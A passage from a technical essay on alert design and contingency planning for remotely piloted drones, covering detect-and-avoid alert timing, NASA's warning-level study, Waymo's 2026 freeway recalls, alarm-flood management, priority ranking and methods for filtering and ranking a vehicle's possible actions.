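| Average time between the alert and the loss of well clear | Whether pilots usually have enough time |
| Percentage of late alerts | How often a pilot has too little time, even if the average looks good |
| Percentage of missed alerts | How often well clear ends without an alert |
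| Percentage of warnings with no earlier corrective alert | How often the pilot must turn with no chance to call the controller |
| Percentage of corrective alerts that are too short | How often the pilot has a chance to call but too little time to use it |

A warning counted as late if it came less than 15 seconds before the loss of well clear. A backup slide sets the limit for a short corrective alert at 14 seconds, about as long as a call to the controller takes.

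These measures need to be read together. If half the warnings come 40 seconds ahead and half come 10 seconds ahead, the average of 25 seconds looks comfortable even though half the warnings are late. Moving every threshold earlier tends to improve all five measures, so a designer who tuned a system on them alone would have no reason to stop moving thresholds earlier. The five measures don't include false alerts. The standard uses a "non-hazard zone" to mark encounters that should not raise an alert, but at the time of the briefing nobody had defined one for these aircraft. The alert ratio partly makes up for this.

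The slides also give benchmark rates of 0.19866 and 0.2516 for the last two measures, from an earlier study by MITRE, a US research organisation. In the charts, the first figure is for warnings with no corrective alert and the second is for short corrective alerts, but the backup slides reverse them. A designer could safely use only their sum, about 0.45.

An alert threshold is useful only if the sensor can detect other aircraft far enough away to meet it. Suppose a drone flying at 100 knots meets an aircraft flying at 170 knots head-on. Under the second definition, a sensor with a range of two nautical miles would first detect the other aircraft about 22 seconds before well clear was lost. Setting the corrective alert to 60 seconds would not make the alert come earlier, because that would require a range of about five nautical miles.

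Most encounters in the simulation were slower or less direct. With a two-mile sensor, warnings still came more than 25 seconds ahead on average for every definition except the fourth, which has the largest zone. At three miles, those three definitions kept almost all of their warning time. Corrective alerts needed at least four miles to keep 90% of theirs. A system with a cheap short-range sensor may therefore give timely warnings but corrective alerts that often come too late for a call to the controller.

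Missed alerts had a different cause. Extending the sensor's range beyond two miles made little difference to them, but the width of its view mattered. The sensor had to see 140 degrees to either side of the nose to cover the other aircraft's position at the first warning in 95% of encounters. The existing radar standard, DO-366, requires 110 degrees. The remaining aircraft approach from behind and to the side, and an earlier threshold doesn't help if the drone can't detect them.

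Tuning can't prevent some short alerts either. Edwards and Chen found that many corrective alerts came within five seconds of the warning, and they attributed this to late turns, climbs or descents by the other aircraft. They also reported that 75–85% of encounters with a corrective alert still went on to a warning, even though the model pilot was responding.

Designers can reduce brief false alerts by requiring confirmation. With Wu and colleagues' settings, an alert appears only when two of the last four updates support it, which filters out a single bad position report. The alert then stays on for four seconds so that it doesn't flicker when an aircraft is near the boundary. The two-of-four rule delays real alerts by at least one update.

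### NASA's test of the warning level

A second threshold can also ease the trade-off, because an early alert can prompt a phone call and a later one can prompt a turn. Some specialists doubted that detect-and-avoid systems needed a second threshold and wanted to reserve warnings for imminent near collisions.

NASA's earlier simulations had not isolated the effect of the extra level, so the agency tested it directly in 2018. In *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, Monk, Fern and colleagues divided 15 experienced pilots into three groups. One group had only the yellow corrective alert. Another also heard "Maneuver Now" when 25 seconds remained, but saw no change on the screen. The third heard the words and saw the symbol turn red, as in the first edition of DO-365.

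Each pilot flew a simulated MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, through four 45-minute scenarios with 15 encounters in each. Every encounter would end in a loss of well clear unless the pilot acted. The first alert came 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 seconds before the loss would occur. The pilots also had to answer chat messages and change radio frequencies.

The groups differed little when the first alert came at 35 seconds or more. The differences appeared in the urgent encounters, which began with 15 or 25 seconds left:

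| | Corrective alert only | Spoken warning | Spoken warning and red symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to send the first command, urgent encounters | 12.6 s | 8.9 s | 8.1 s |
| Called the controller before turning, urgent encounters | 76% | 42% | 12% |
| Called the controller before turning, other encounters | 87% | 84% | 94% |
| Lost well clear, urgent encounters | 47.1% | 40.8% | 15.5% |

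With 15 seconds left, a pilot who took the first group's average time would have left the aircraft about two seconds to turn, compared with seven for the third group's average. Most of the pilots' failures came from calling the controller when there was no time to do so, which caused 39 losses of well clear in the first group, 17 in the second and four in the third. The pilots with the full warning were also the most likely to call when they had time, so the extra level did not simply make them hurry.

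The evidence for the spoken warning is stronger than the evidence for the red symbol. Both groups with a warning responded significantly faster than the group without one, but their response times did not differ significantly from each other. The second group's poor record on staying well clear was also partly due to two pilots, who each had one bad session in which they kept trying to avoid traffic by climbing or descending in an aircraft too slow for this to work. Still, pilots gave a plausible reason for wanting the symbol. All three spoken alerts begin with "Traffic", so a pilot talking to a controller can easily miss a change in the words that follow.

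Monk and colleagues studied only 15 pilots, and their significance tests treat about 300 encounters as separate observations, although encounters flown by the same pilot are likely to resemble each other. They reported no significance test for the calls or losses of well clear. The gap between 76% and 12% is large enough that the warning probably changed what pilots did first, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

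The design also provides little evidence about false alerts, because pilots met a real conflict about every three minutes and had no reason to doubt what they heard. In the invented example above, five alerts in six would be false. If pilots facing that rate spent an extra six seconds checking whether an alert was real, the best group's average response would rise from eight seconds to 14, leaving one second in the most urgent encounters.

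### Waymo's closed lanes

False alerts are easy to notice because the pilot hears them, but a missed alert is usually discovered only when someone else sees what happened. This happened repeatedly in 2026 to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

Waymo described the first cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said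 that his car sped up during a ride that month despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It described the defect as putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The second fault is a missed detection. In the first, the car detects the closure but ranks it too low and enters it to avoid something else, so a lower detection threshold would not help. Waymo's wording does not specify how many of the seven cars had each fault.

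Waymo addressed both problems by improving how its cars recognize construction zones, giving those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and making cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. A low threshold makes sense for slowing down, because it usually does less harm than a needless stop on a freeway. All the cars had the new software by 29 June.

The incidents continued, and Waymo counted eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three cars entered a closed lane on 5 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris, and the officers blocked it with their vehicles (Police1, *Driverless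 Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day. On 19 November it filed two recalls, and Rivers writes that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerns the closed lanes. Waymo had taken the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries in these events.

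The other recall concerns officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Designers must decide how long an instruction should remain valid after the person giving it is out of sight, much as designers of detect-and-avoid systems decide how long to keep an alert on the screen.

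These counts don't give a missed-alert rate, because Waymo's published figure of over half a million trips a week covers surface streets and not freeways. To estimate one, an investigator would need a list of the closures the cars encountered, from a source other than the cars. Road agencies could list planned closures, but not a police traffic break that began minutes earlier, which the car has to recognise for itself.

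Waymo does not state in its filing for the first recall whether any of the cars requested remote assistance, and neither does the California regulator in the statements that CBS News and Kelety quote. The changes Waymo lists in the filing include "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that enter a freeway construction zone. This suggests that assistants could previously do less for a car in such a zone, but it doesn't establish whether any car requested their help or what they saw.

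The incidents are therefore not evidence that remote assistants failed. If a car mistook a closed lane for an open one and did not request help, an assistant waiting for requests had no proposal to reject, and a rule requiring approval for difficult manoeuvres would not have applied. If a car recognised the closure but entered to avoid another hazard, an alert could have brought in a person, provided there was time to respond. Before California lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

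## Handling several alerts at once

Two correct alerts can require opposite actions. Suppose an aircraft approaches the pipeline drone from the right, and the detect-and-avoid system recommends a left turn, but a second alert warns of restricted airspace 200 metres to the left. There can also be too many alerts to read in time. If a low-battery alert arrives among 30 others, the pilot may not read it until the drone can no longer reach its base. The FAA rule on crew alerts therefore requires them to stay intelligible when several occur together.

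### How one fault sets off many alerts

Designers often write alerts one at a time, with one sensor reading triggering one message. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a report for the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, describes an older argument from the nuclear industry that this works only when a system has few alerts and their causes are independent. On a drone, several alerts often share a cause. If the power distribution board fails, the drone may report low motor voltage, a lost camera and a weak radio within a second.

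Engineers at refineries, chemical works and other process plants call such a burst an alarm flood. Schliemann-Haug cites a field study in which a partial blackout on a tanker set off 206 alerts in 115 seconds. At five seconds each, an engineer would need 17 minutes to read them. At the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, operators received a new alert every two or three seconds for hours, which made it harder for them to bring an incident under control.

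Repeated alerts are a routine nuisance even outside alert floods. The International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA) represents the local experts who guide ships in and out of port. In IMPA's *Results of a Survey on Bridge Alert Management* (2026), 71% of 632 pilots said that more than 70% of the alerts they met were repeats for the same situation, and 72% said that crews silenced more than 70% of alerts without taking any action. Some described ships where one member of the bridge team had the job of silencing alerts. The respondents were about a tenth of the pilots IMPA represents, and those annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to respond. The pilots also estimated these figures from memory.

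### Merging, tracing and holding back

The simplest remedy is to merge alerts that report the same thing. If two temperature sensors on one motor both cross their limits, the pilot needs only one message. One sensor can also produce duplicates if its reading hovers around the threshold. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes software agents running a simulated chemical plant, uses a common solution called hysteresis. An alert starts when the reading reaches a limit L, but clears only when the reading falls below L − h. With a limit of 95°C and an h of 3°C, a motor that wavers between 94°C and 96°C raises one alert instead of a new one each time it returns to 95°C.

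Merging alerts can also hide important ones. The International Maritime Organization's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) says that ships should, if practicable, have no more than one alert for each situation, but it restricts how designers combine them. A combined alert may contain only alerts of the same priority, so a serious alert can't be hidden under a lower priority. Each new alert that joins the group must trigger the combined alert again. The crew can silence the group temporarily but normally can't acknowledge it as a whole.

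The next remedy is to trace different symptoms to a common cause. If the drone's motor voltage, camera and radio all fail together, the software can report a probable power fault and list the three symptoms underneath. The European rules for large aeroplanes describe "collector messages" that combine related alerts in this way. When an aeroplane's hydraulic systems all degrade, the crew sees a single message, so they don't follow a procedure written for the loss of only one.

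A diagnosis must be more accurate when software acts on it automatically than when an engineer checks it first. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) presents a test for software that traces floods of alerts in telephone networks to the equipment at fault. It scores the software's first guess separately from its first three, because an automatic repair acts on one answer while an engineer can check three devices. A drone that reroutes power by itself should therefore be judged on its first guess. The paper also reports that every alert in its data originally carried, by mistake, a label giving its role in the fault. A program that only looked for the word "root" would have ranked the right equipment first in 70% of incidents. Anyone who tests a drone's diagnostic software on simulated faults should check the data for similar giveaways.

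A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. If the camera failed independently just before the power fault, grouping its failure with the other symptoms hides a second problem. This is a good reason to keep the symptoms accessible to the pilot.

After merging and tracing alerts, the system can hold back those that need no action now. Alerts caused by planned events are easy candidates. *AlertGuardian* (2026), a study of alerts at a large internet company, found that scheduled restarts of one machine caused a surge of alerts every night. A drone operator could suppress the "camera not recording" alert while the drone flies to the pipeline with its camera switched off.

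An alert can stay suppressed after the reason for suppressing it has gone. In interviews for the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), particle accelerator operators said they had to remember which alerts they had bypassed, and some kept personal lists. One forgot a bypassed alert until something else in the system looked wrong. The guide recommends that the control system keep track instead. On the drone, each suppression could end automatically when the camera comes on or after ten minutes, whichever comes first.

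### Ranking by consequence and time to respond

The remaining alerts must be ranked. Process plants follow ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, the international standard based on it. Engineers review every proposed alert before the plant uses it, a procedure called rationalisation. According to Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, they first check that the alert is valid. They then record what happens if nobody responds, the likely cause, the corrective action and the time the operator has to respond. They assign a priority after recording this information. An alert ranks higher when its consequence is more severe and the operator has less time.

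An alert fails the procedure if it has no useful response or leaves too little time for one. Schliemann-Haug reports that specialists typically set a minimum response time of ten minutes and rarely keep proposed alerts that allow less than five. Drone alerts often allow far less. The 25-second detect-and-avoid warning would fail this test, and a plant engineer would probably automate the response. Drone designers can use the same ranking method, but they can't assume that a pilot will have as much time as a plant operator to work through the list.

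The standards also recommend how often each priority should occur:

| Measure | Target | Level at which a plant should act, according to Emerson |
|---|---|---|
| Low-priority alerts | About 80% | Below 50% |
| Medium-priority alerts | About 15% | Above 25% |
| High-priority alerts | About 5% | Above 15% |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alerts | Below 1% | Above 5% |

High priority loses its value if engineers give it to every alert. Hills analysed a company's alert data and found that high-priority alerts averaged five to six times the standard's 5% share, which would be 25–30% of all alerts.

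The percentages are easy to misapply, because a plant can count the alerts in its software or the alerts that sound. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* describes which to count as a common question in training courses. The table in IEC 62682 refers to alerts that sound. A drone with five high-priority alerts out of 100 possible ones has the right proportion in its software, but most of the alerts its pilot hears may be high-priority if one of those five has a faulty sensor and sounds 40 times a day. The percentages are averages over at least 30 days, so they are a poor guide to any one emergency, when most of the alerts may deserve a high priority.

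### Four priorities on a ship's bridge

The IMO's 2010 standard divides alerts on a ship's bridge into four priorities:

| Priority | Condition |
|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life, or to the ship and its machinery, requiring immediate action |
| Alarm | Requires immediate attention and action to avoid a hazardous situation |
| Warning | Requires immediate attention but no immediate action; could become hazardous |
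| Caution | Requires more than ordinary attention |

A warning is the most urgent alert level on an aeroplane's flight deck but the second lowest on a ship's bridge. A company that controls both drones and unmanned vessels from one room would have to choose one set of names for alert levels or expect mistakes.

By default, the bridge display groups alerts by priority and lists those of equal priority in the order they occurred. It therefore lists the alarm that started first ahead of a later one, even if the later one leaves the crew less time to respond. Schliemann-Haug criticises the maritime industry for adopting priority categories without a method for ranking alerts within them or for establishing how long the crew has to respond. The European aviation rules require designers to rank warnings and cautions within each level. Audible alerts also need an order, because two spoken alerts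 at once may both be unintelligible. According to FAA guidance collected by the US Department of Transportation (2013), one audible alert should finish before another of equal or lower urgency begins.

An alert's priority on the bridge can also rise even though the hazard hasn't changed. If nobody acknowledges a warning, the system must repeat it or turn it into an alarm within five minutes. This makes a forgotten warning harder to miss, but an officer who sees a new alarm can't assume the situation has got worse.

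The standard's future is uncertain. In January 2026 the marine engineers' institute IMarEST urged the IMO to write separate rules for engine rooms, according to Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*. IMPA (2026) says that the IMO sub-committee working on engine-room alerts has rejected the bridge standard's approach and concluded that a better one is needed.

### ALARMS: from sensor alerts to hazards

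A research project for NASA attempted to trace causes and rank hazards in one system. Carlin, Schurr and Marecki (2012), in *ALARMS*, a paper first published in 2010, describe an "Alerting and Reasoning Management System" for airline cockpits. They began with a table of 60 aircraft subsystems and 20 hazards, such as bad weather or flying at the wrong altitude. Each entry in this hazard matrix gives the most urgent alert that a subsystem can issue about a hazard. For example, the ground-proximity system can issue a warning about weather but only an advisory about a system failure. The levels depend on how soon someone must deal with the hazard:

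| Level | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Directive | Under 10 seconds |
| Warning | 10–15 seconds |
| Caution | Under 40 seconds |
| Advisory | Not critical |

The software then infers the hazards from the alerts, using a network of probabilities. The network follows a rule called "noisy-or", in which each hazard has its own chance of triggering an alert, and there is no alert only if none of the hazards present triggers it. If one hazard triggers an alert 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, the chance of an alert when both are present is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80%.

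Combining alerts from two instruments can give stronger evidence than either alert alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that an aircraft is at the wrong altitude 1% of the time, and that each instrument alerts 90% of the time when the altitude is wrong and 5% of the time when it is correct. An alert from one instrument, before the other has reported, raises the probability of a real deviation from 1% to about 15%. If the second instrument also alerts, the probability rises to about 77%. The 77% figure holds only if the instruments fail independently. If both take their altitude from the same faulty sensor, the probability stays at about 15% after the second alert.

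A planner then decides how much of the work to leave to the pilot. Carlin and colleagues scored the planner higher when the pilot handled a hazard than when the automation did, but they assumed the automation was faster. Their demonstration had four sensor systems, two hazards (weather and altitude) and a 20-second deadline. With plenty of time, the planner gave both hazards to the pilot. As the deadline approached, it kept the more important hazard with the pilot and gave the other to the automation. When the user made altitude more important than weather, the planner gave altitude to the pilot and weather to the automation instead.

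The demonstration shows that the method can produce sensible plans on a small problem. It didn't test whether pilots made better decisions or whether the probabilities were accurate. Finding the best plan took 40.5 seconds, longer than the time limit for a caution, so the researchers proposed calculating plans in advance and storing them in a table. With 20 hazards, each either absent or at one of four levels, a complete table would need about 95 trillion entries. Limiting it to two active hazards at a time would cut this to 3,121, but the table would then have no plans for three or more hazards at once.

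*An Integrated Alerting and Notification System Utilizing Stages of Automation* (Saffell, Alexander and colleagues, 2011) describes the project's display, which the team developed from interviews with four pilots. The display opens on the most critical hazard, but the pilot can select another and press a button to return to the recommended one. Coloured bars show how certain the system is about each hazard's level. The prototype ran on simulated data.

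### Priorities that change with the mission

In the ALARMS demonstration, changing the phase of flight from cruise to landing made the planner hand work to the automation earlier, because the model assumed that pilots are less efficient during landing. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, argues more broadly that alerts should be ranked by how much they matter to the mission. It mainly criticizes software that ranks alerts by how unusual a reading is, because a large deviation in equipment that the mission doesn't need may matter less than a small drift in equipment that it does. A sensor that is irrelevant in transit may also be critical during an attack, so a ranking tuned for one phase will be wrong in others.

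According to the article, each alert should also show the basis for its estimates, so that the operator can see why it ranks where it does and overrule the ranking if an assumption is wrong. This is the more persuasive half of the argument, because any ranking will sometimes be wrong. The article's main example is weaker. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S McCain collided with a tanker after steering control had moved between bridge stations without the helmsman realising. The information was available but the crew didn't absorb it. The collision shows the harm poor presentation can do, but not that a ranking by mission phase would have prevented it, and the article reports no trial of one.

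Three alerts from the pipeline drone show how much the phase can matter (the figures are invented). Within a few seconds, the drone reports that it is drifting towards restricted airspace, that it is six metres too high but already descending to the correct height, and that its radio link is weakening. The pilot has 40 seconds to correct the drift and 20 seconds to save the link.

| Alert | During inspection | Rank | During landing | Rank |
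|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift towards restricted airspace | Could meet other aircraft; 40 s | 1 | Could meet other aircraft; 40 s | 2 |
| Weak radio link | Drone returns to base by itself and the job stops; 20 s | 2 | Nobody can stop the descent if a person walks underneath; 20 s | 1 |
| Slightly too high, correcting itself | No harm expected | Held back | A wrong height reading could cause a hard landing; 30 s | 3 |

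This ranking puts harm to people first and uses time to order alerts with similar harm. During the inspection, the system holds back the height alert and shows it only if the drone is still too high after ten seconds. During landing, the height reading determines when the drone slows down, so the pilot should check that reading against a second sensor. A gust may have caused both the drift and the extra height, and the display can show this, but the airspace alert has to stay because the drone is still near the boundary.

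Ranking alerts by harm alone can leave one problem unfixed when there was time to fix both. Suppose that during the inspection the pilot needs 15 seconds to correct the drift and 10 to switch to a backup radio. If the pilot corrects the drift first, the radio switch finishes after 25 seconds, which is five seconds too late. Switching the radio first lets the pilot meet both deadlines, with the radio done after 10 seconds and the drift after 25. But if correcting the drift takes 35 seconds, a pilot who starts with the radio will miss the airspace deadline. When the times are uncertain, it is safer for the pilot to start with the more harmful problem and let the software switch radios.

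### The case for fixed priorities

Fixed priorities are easier to learn. A pilot who has practised turning at "Maneuver Now" shouldn't have to remember whether the phrase means something milder during landing. They are also easier to test. A drone with 30 alerts and five mission phases has 30 priorities to check if they are fixed and 150 if they depend on the phase. A system that changes priorities must also detect the phase correctly. If the drone's software still registers the pipeline inspection phase after the pilot has begun to land, it will hold back the height alert when the pilot most needs it.

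Fixed alert settings seem to be part of what annoys ships' crews. In IMPA's survey, 62% of pilots said that over 70% of alerts were related to the ship's operational condition, and some asked for settings that take the context into account. Under the European aviation rules, certain alerts may need a higher level in some phases of flight. The rules also call for designers to document their reasons for the ranking and evaluate alerts both individually and in combination.

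A designer can keep most of the predictability by fixing what each level means and letting only the alert's level depend on the phase of flight. A warning would always require an immediate response, but a weak link might be an advisory during inspection and a warning during landing. Engineers could approve the table of levels before the flight, and the screen could show the current phase so the pilot can correct it. Software that works out a new order during the flight can adapt to situations the table doesn't cover, but nobody can check every order in advance, and it may rearrange the list while the pilot is reading it.

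## Drawing up and ranking the possible actions

Ranking alerts determines which problem to deal with first. The response to that problem depends on which actions the vehicle can take and how the planner ranks them.

### The usual actions

Drones and driverless cars generally choose from a short list of possible actions. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes most of the drone actions below.

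| Vehicle | Action | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Continue | Enough battery and working parts to finish | The fault may get worse in the air |
| Drone | Hold (hover or circle) | Battery and clear air | Uses energy without ending the problem |
| Drone | Replan the route or tasks | A current map and time to compute | May give up part of the job |
| Drone | Divert | Another landing site within reach | Someone has to fetch the drone |
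| Drone | Return to base | Enough battery for the whole trip | Can be a long flight with a fault |
| Drone | Land at once | Clear ground below | The ground may be unsuitable |
| Drone | End the flight with a deliberate crash | A place where it will hurt nobody | Usually destroys the drone |
| Car | Continue | A road the software can handle | May take the car further into trouble |
| Car | Reroute | A turning before the blockage | No help once the car is inside it |
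| Car | Pull over | A shoulder or kerb space, and sensors that can find it | May require a lane change with a fault |
| Car | Stop in lane | Working brakes | Traffic behind may hit the car |

The right list of actions depends on the place as well as the vehicle. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a plan for drones that carry spare parts to an offshore wind farm. If something goes wrong, the drone can return home or, as a last resort, deliberately crash into the sea to protect the crews and turbines. They rule out a deliberate crash for a drone delivering disaster aid, because there is no known safe place for it to come down and the relief effort may need it again.

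They also distinguish tactical responses, such as gliding to a field after an engine fails, from strategic ones, which change the goals of the mission. Drones today typically follow preset procedures that are purely tactical. Such a procedure may send a cargo drone home if its drop site is blocked. A strategic planner could have it make its other deliveries first and then try the site again. *A decision-making framework for safe operations of unmanned aerial vehicles* describes a scheme for drones over cities that includes the option of replanning a shortened mission. The pipeline drone could inspect one more section on its way home, but only if that action is on the planner's list.

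Giving a system more actions to choose from doesn't always help. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that researchers tried speed changes as a way for quadrotors and air taxis to avoid collisions. Changing speed helped only a little in the last minute or so before a collision, though it may be more useful earlier.

### Removing what the vehicle cannot do

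The planner should remove impossible actions before ranking, because they can score well. Suppose the pipeline drone is five minutes from base with four minutes of battery left. If the planner scores "return to base" on the assumption that the drone arrives, it may rank this action first. Subtracting a penalty for the short battery might not prevent this, because a large enough benefit would outweigh the penalty. Removing the action also prevents a hurried pilot from choosing it.

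*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) sets out such a filter for drones that respond to people's requests. The software interprets the request, plans a manoeuvre and allows it only if four conditions all hold:

Safe = TerrainSafe and SeparationSafe and EnvelopeSafe and ConfidenceAdequate

The manoeuvre must keep the drone clear of the ground, away from neighbouring drones and within its physical limits, and the software must rate its information as reliable enough. If a condition fails, the software reduces, delays or rejects the manoeuvre, or replaces it with a safer one. For example, a drone that can't safely turn by 60 degrees may still be able to turn by 40.

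The filter may be wrong, so the display should list the actions the planner removed and why, for example "base: out of range by 400 metres". A pilot who knows that the wind has just dropped can then question the result.

Designers also need to separate physical limits from rules. No pilot can keep a drone flying on an empty battery, but a drone with a failing motor might do less harm by crossing the corner of a restricted zone than by coming down on a road. A filter that treats both kinds of limit as absolute would hide the restricted-zone route from the reviewer.

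Sometimes the filter rules out every action, or the planner runs out of time before it finds a path. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) describes a planner that weighs the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. If its search for a path to one landing site reaches the time limit, it tries the remaining sites in order of usefulness. It also keeps a simpler minimum-risk path as a fallback. A multirotor drone can keep "land at once" as its fallback, since landing at once needs no search.

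### NASA's four classes of flight path

Sankararaman and Krishnakumar, in *Towards A Computational Framework for Autonomous Decision-Making in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, proposed a way to sort a small drone's possible flight paths by predicted risk. They developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center for flights over cities. The software tests each path for risk factors, such as a flat battery or a collision, and the scheme has four classes:

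| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal and safe | The risk factors are extremely unlikely |
| Off-nominal but safe | They are likelier than usual, but still unlikely enough |
| Unsafe: abort | The drone gives up the mission and returns to a landing site |
| Unsafe: ditch | The drone gives up the mission and comes down where it will damage no property |

For each risk factor, the software compares the drone's capability, C, with the path's requirement, R. The margin is G = C − R, and the path is unsafe where G is negative. For the battery, C could be the remaining charge and R the charge needed to fly the path. Wind and future power demand make both uncertain, so the software calculates the probability that G is negative. It repeats this for every moment until the path ends, which also shows when the path is likely to become unsafe.

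In one example, an eight-rotor drone can fly for about 15 minutes. The predicted probability of a flat battery starts near zero and passes 80% about 800 seconds ahead, so the researchers conclude that it would be risky to approve a longer path. But 80% is far too high for a safety limit, and a real planner would have to reject shorter paths too. Under this scheme, the designer sets the limit according to how serious the consequences of each risk would be.

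In another example, the probability of coming too close to a moving obstacle passes 80% at about 520 seconds, roughly 100 seconds after the prediction begins. It then falls as the drone moves away and rises again when the drone turns back. A planner that checked only the end of the path, or only the next minute, could miss one of these dangers.

The method determines only whether a path is safe and does not rank the four classes. Sankararaman and Krishnakumar leave choosing between aborting and ditching to future work, along with combining several risk factors. For the pipeline drone, returning to base and landing in the surveyed field would both count as aborting, and the scheme does not rank one above the other.

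In *Computational Architecture for Autonomous Decision-Making in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Sankararaman and Goebel later compared running the software on the drone, on a remote server, or on both. A remote server has more computing power and is easier to upgrade. A drone that does all the work itself needs a more capable computer, but it can still plan when the link to the server fails. Dividing the work between the two means sending data back and forth in every round of prediction and planning. If the server does everything, the drone only has to send its sensor data and receive the result.

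### Three ways to present a proposal

A planner can give the reviewer a single instruction, a ranked list or a display of directions to avoid. Each leaves the reviewer with a different share of the decision:

| Form | Who chooses the action | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction | The software | Seconds remain and the actions are simple | The reviewer can't see the alternatives |
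| Ranked list | The reviewer, from the software's options | Minutes remain and the actions differ in kind | The best action may be missing |
| Directions to avoid | The reviewer | Many similar actions would work | The reviewer needs time to choose among them |

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives the crew one instruction, such as to descend at 1,500 feet a minute. *Analysis of DAA Alerting and Guidance using reconstructed trajectories*, by Theunissen, Schlössels and colleagues, contrasts this with the guidance for remote pilots in DO-365, a standard for detect-and-avoid (DAA) systems. The remote pilot's display shows the headings and altitudes that would lead to a loss of well clear, meaning the drone would come too close to another aircraft, and the pilot chooses from the rest. The standards committee calls this "suggestive guidance".

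According to the documentation for NASA's *DAIDALUS*, the software calculates this guidance as bands. A band is a range of values for the drone's direction, ground speed, vertical speed or altitude, with one of these labels:

| Label | What a manoeuvre in this range would do |
|---|---|
| NONE | Cause no conflict |
| FAR | Lead to a preventive alert (off by default) |
| MID | Lead to a corrective alert |
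| NEAR | Lead to a warning |
| RECOVERY | Regain well clear in good time |

In this invented example, a drone is flying due north. Headings from 340° to 030° are NEAR, those from 030° to 050° are MID and all others are NONE. The pilot can turn left past 340° or right past 050°. The left turn is shorter, but the pilot may know that a helicopter is about to take off on that side. The software would need this information too before it could give a good single instruction.

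DAIDALUS calculates RECOVERY bands only when no NONE bands are left. An operator can also set it to reduce the required separation step by step until it finds a manoeuvre that works or reaches the near-collision distance. This gives the pilot some guidance even when every option is bad.

By default, the software assumes that the drone turns instantly, which can make the bands too optimistic. NASA recommends the default settings only as a reference for an ideal system with perfect information. Other settings assume a turn of 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. A 60-degree turn takes 20 seconds at the faster rate but 40 at the slower one, which is too long to complete within the 25 seconds of a warning.

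A band display can also help prevent a dangerous turn before any alert. Theunissen and colleagues reconstructed eight collisions and near collisions from 1972 to 2015, including the 2015 collision between an F-16 and a small Cessna at Moncks Corner. The two aircraft were on course to pass a little over a nautical mile apart until the F-16 turned left, about 25 seconds before they would have been closest. A warning would have come less than 15 seconds before the collision, but the display would have marked left turns as dangerous at least 80 seconds before it.

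The researchers think the display would probably have stopped the F-16 pilot from turning. They can't test this, since it depends on what the pilot would have noticed and done. The Cessna's pilot, who was flying straight, would have seen no bands before the late warning.

A ranked list is the better choice for the pipeline drone, because bands can show which headings are clear of traffic but not whether a field is a better place to land than the base.

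### A fixed order of rules

The four ranking methods below can rank the same actions differently. Suppose the pipeline drone's hot motor has a 0.5% chance of failing in each minute of flight, and a failure counts as a loss of 1,000 units. These figures are invented and separate from those in earlier examples.

| Action | Time in the air | Chance of failure | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 12 min | 5.8% | 0 |
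| Return to base | 5 min | 2.5% | 5 |
| Land in the surveyed field | 1.5 min | 0.7% | 13 |
| Land at once | 0.3 min | 0.15% | 33 |

The other drawbacks include an unfinished inspection and the trouble of fetching the drone. Landing at once also puts people below at risk.

The simplest method is to follow rules in a fixed order. For example, the drone could return to base if it has enough battery, land in the nearest surveyed field if it doesn't, and land at once if it can't reach a field. This drone has enough battery, and the first rule checks nothing else, so it would return even if the motor was almost certain to fail on the way.

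TCAS uses much more complex rules. As Katz and colleagues explain, it first projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they will pass too close too soon, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second delay for the pilot. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the weakest instruction in that direction that gives enough. In their example, which requires 400 feet of separation, TCAS chooses a descent at 1,500 feet a minute because gentler instructions would give too little separation and a descent at 2,500 feet a minute would be stronger than necessary.

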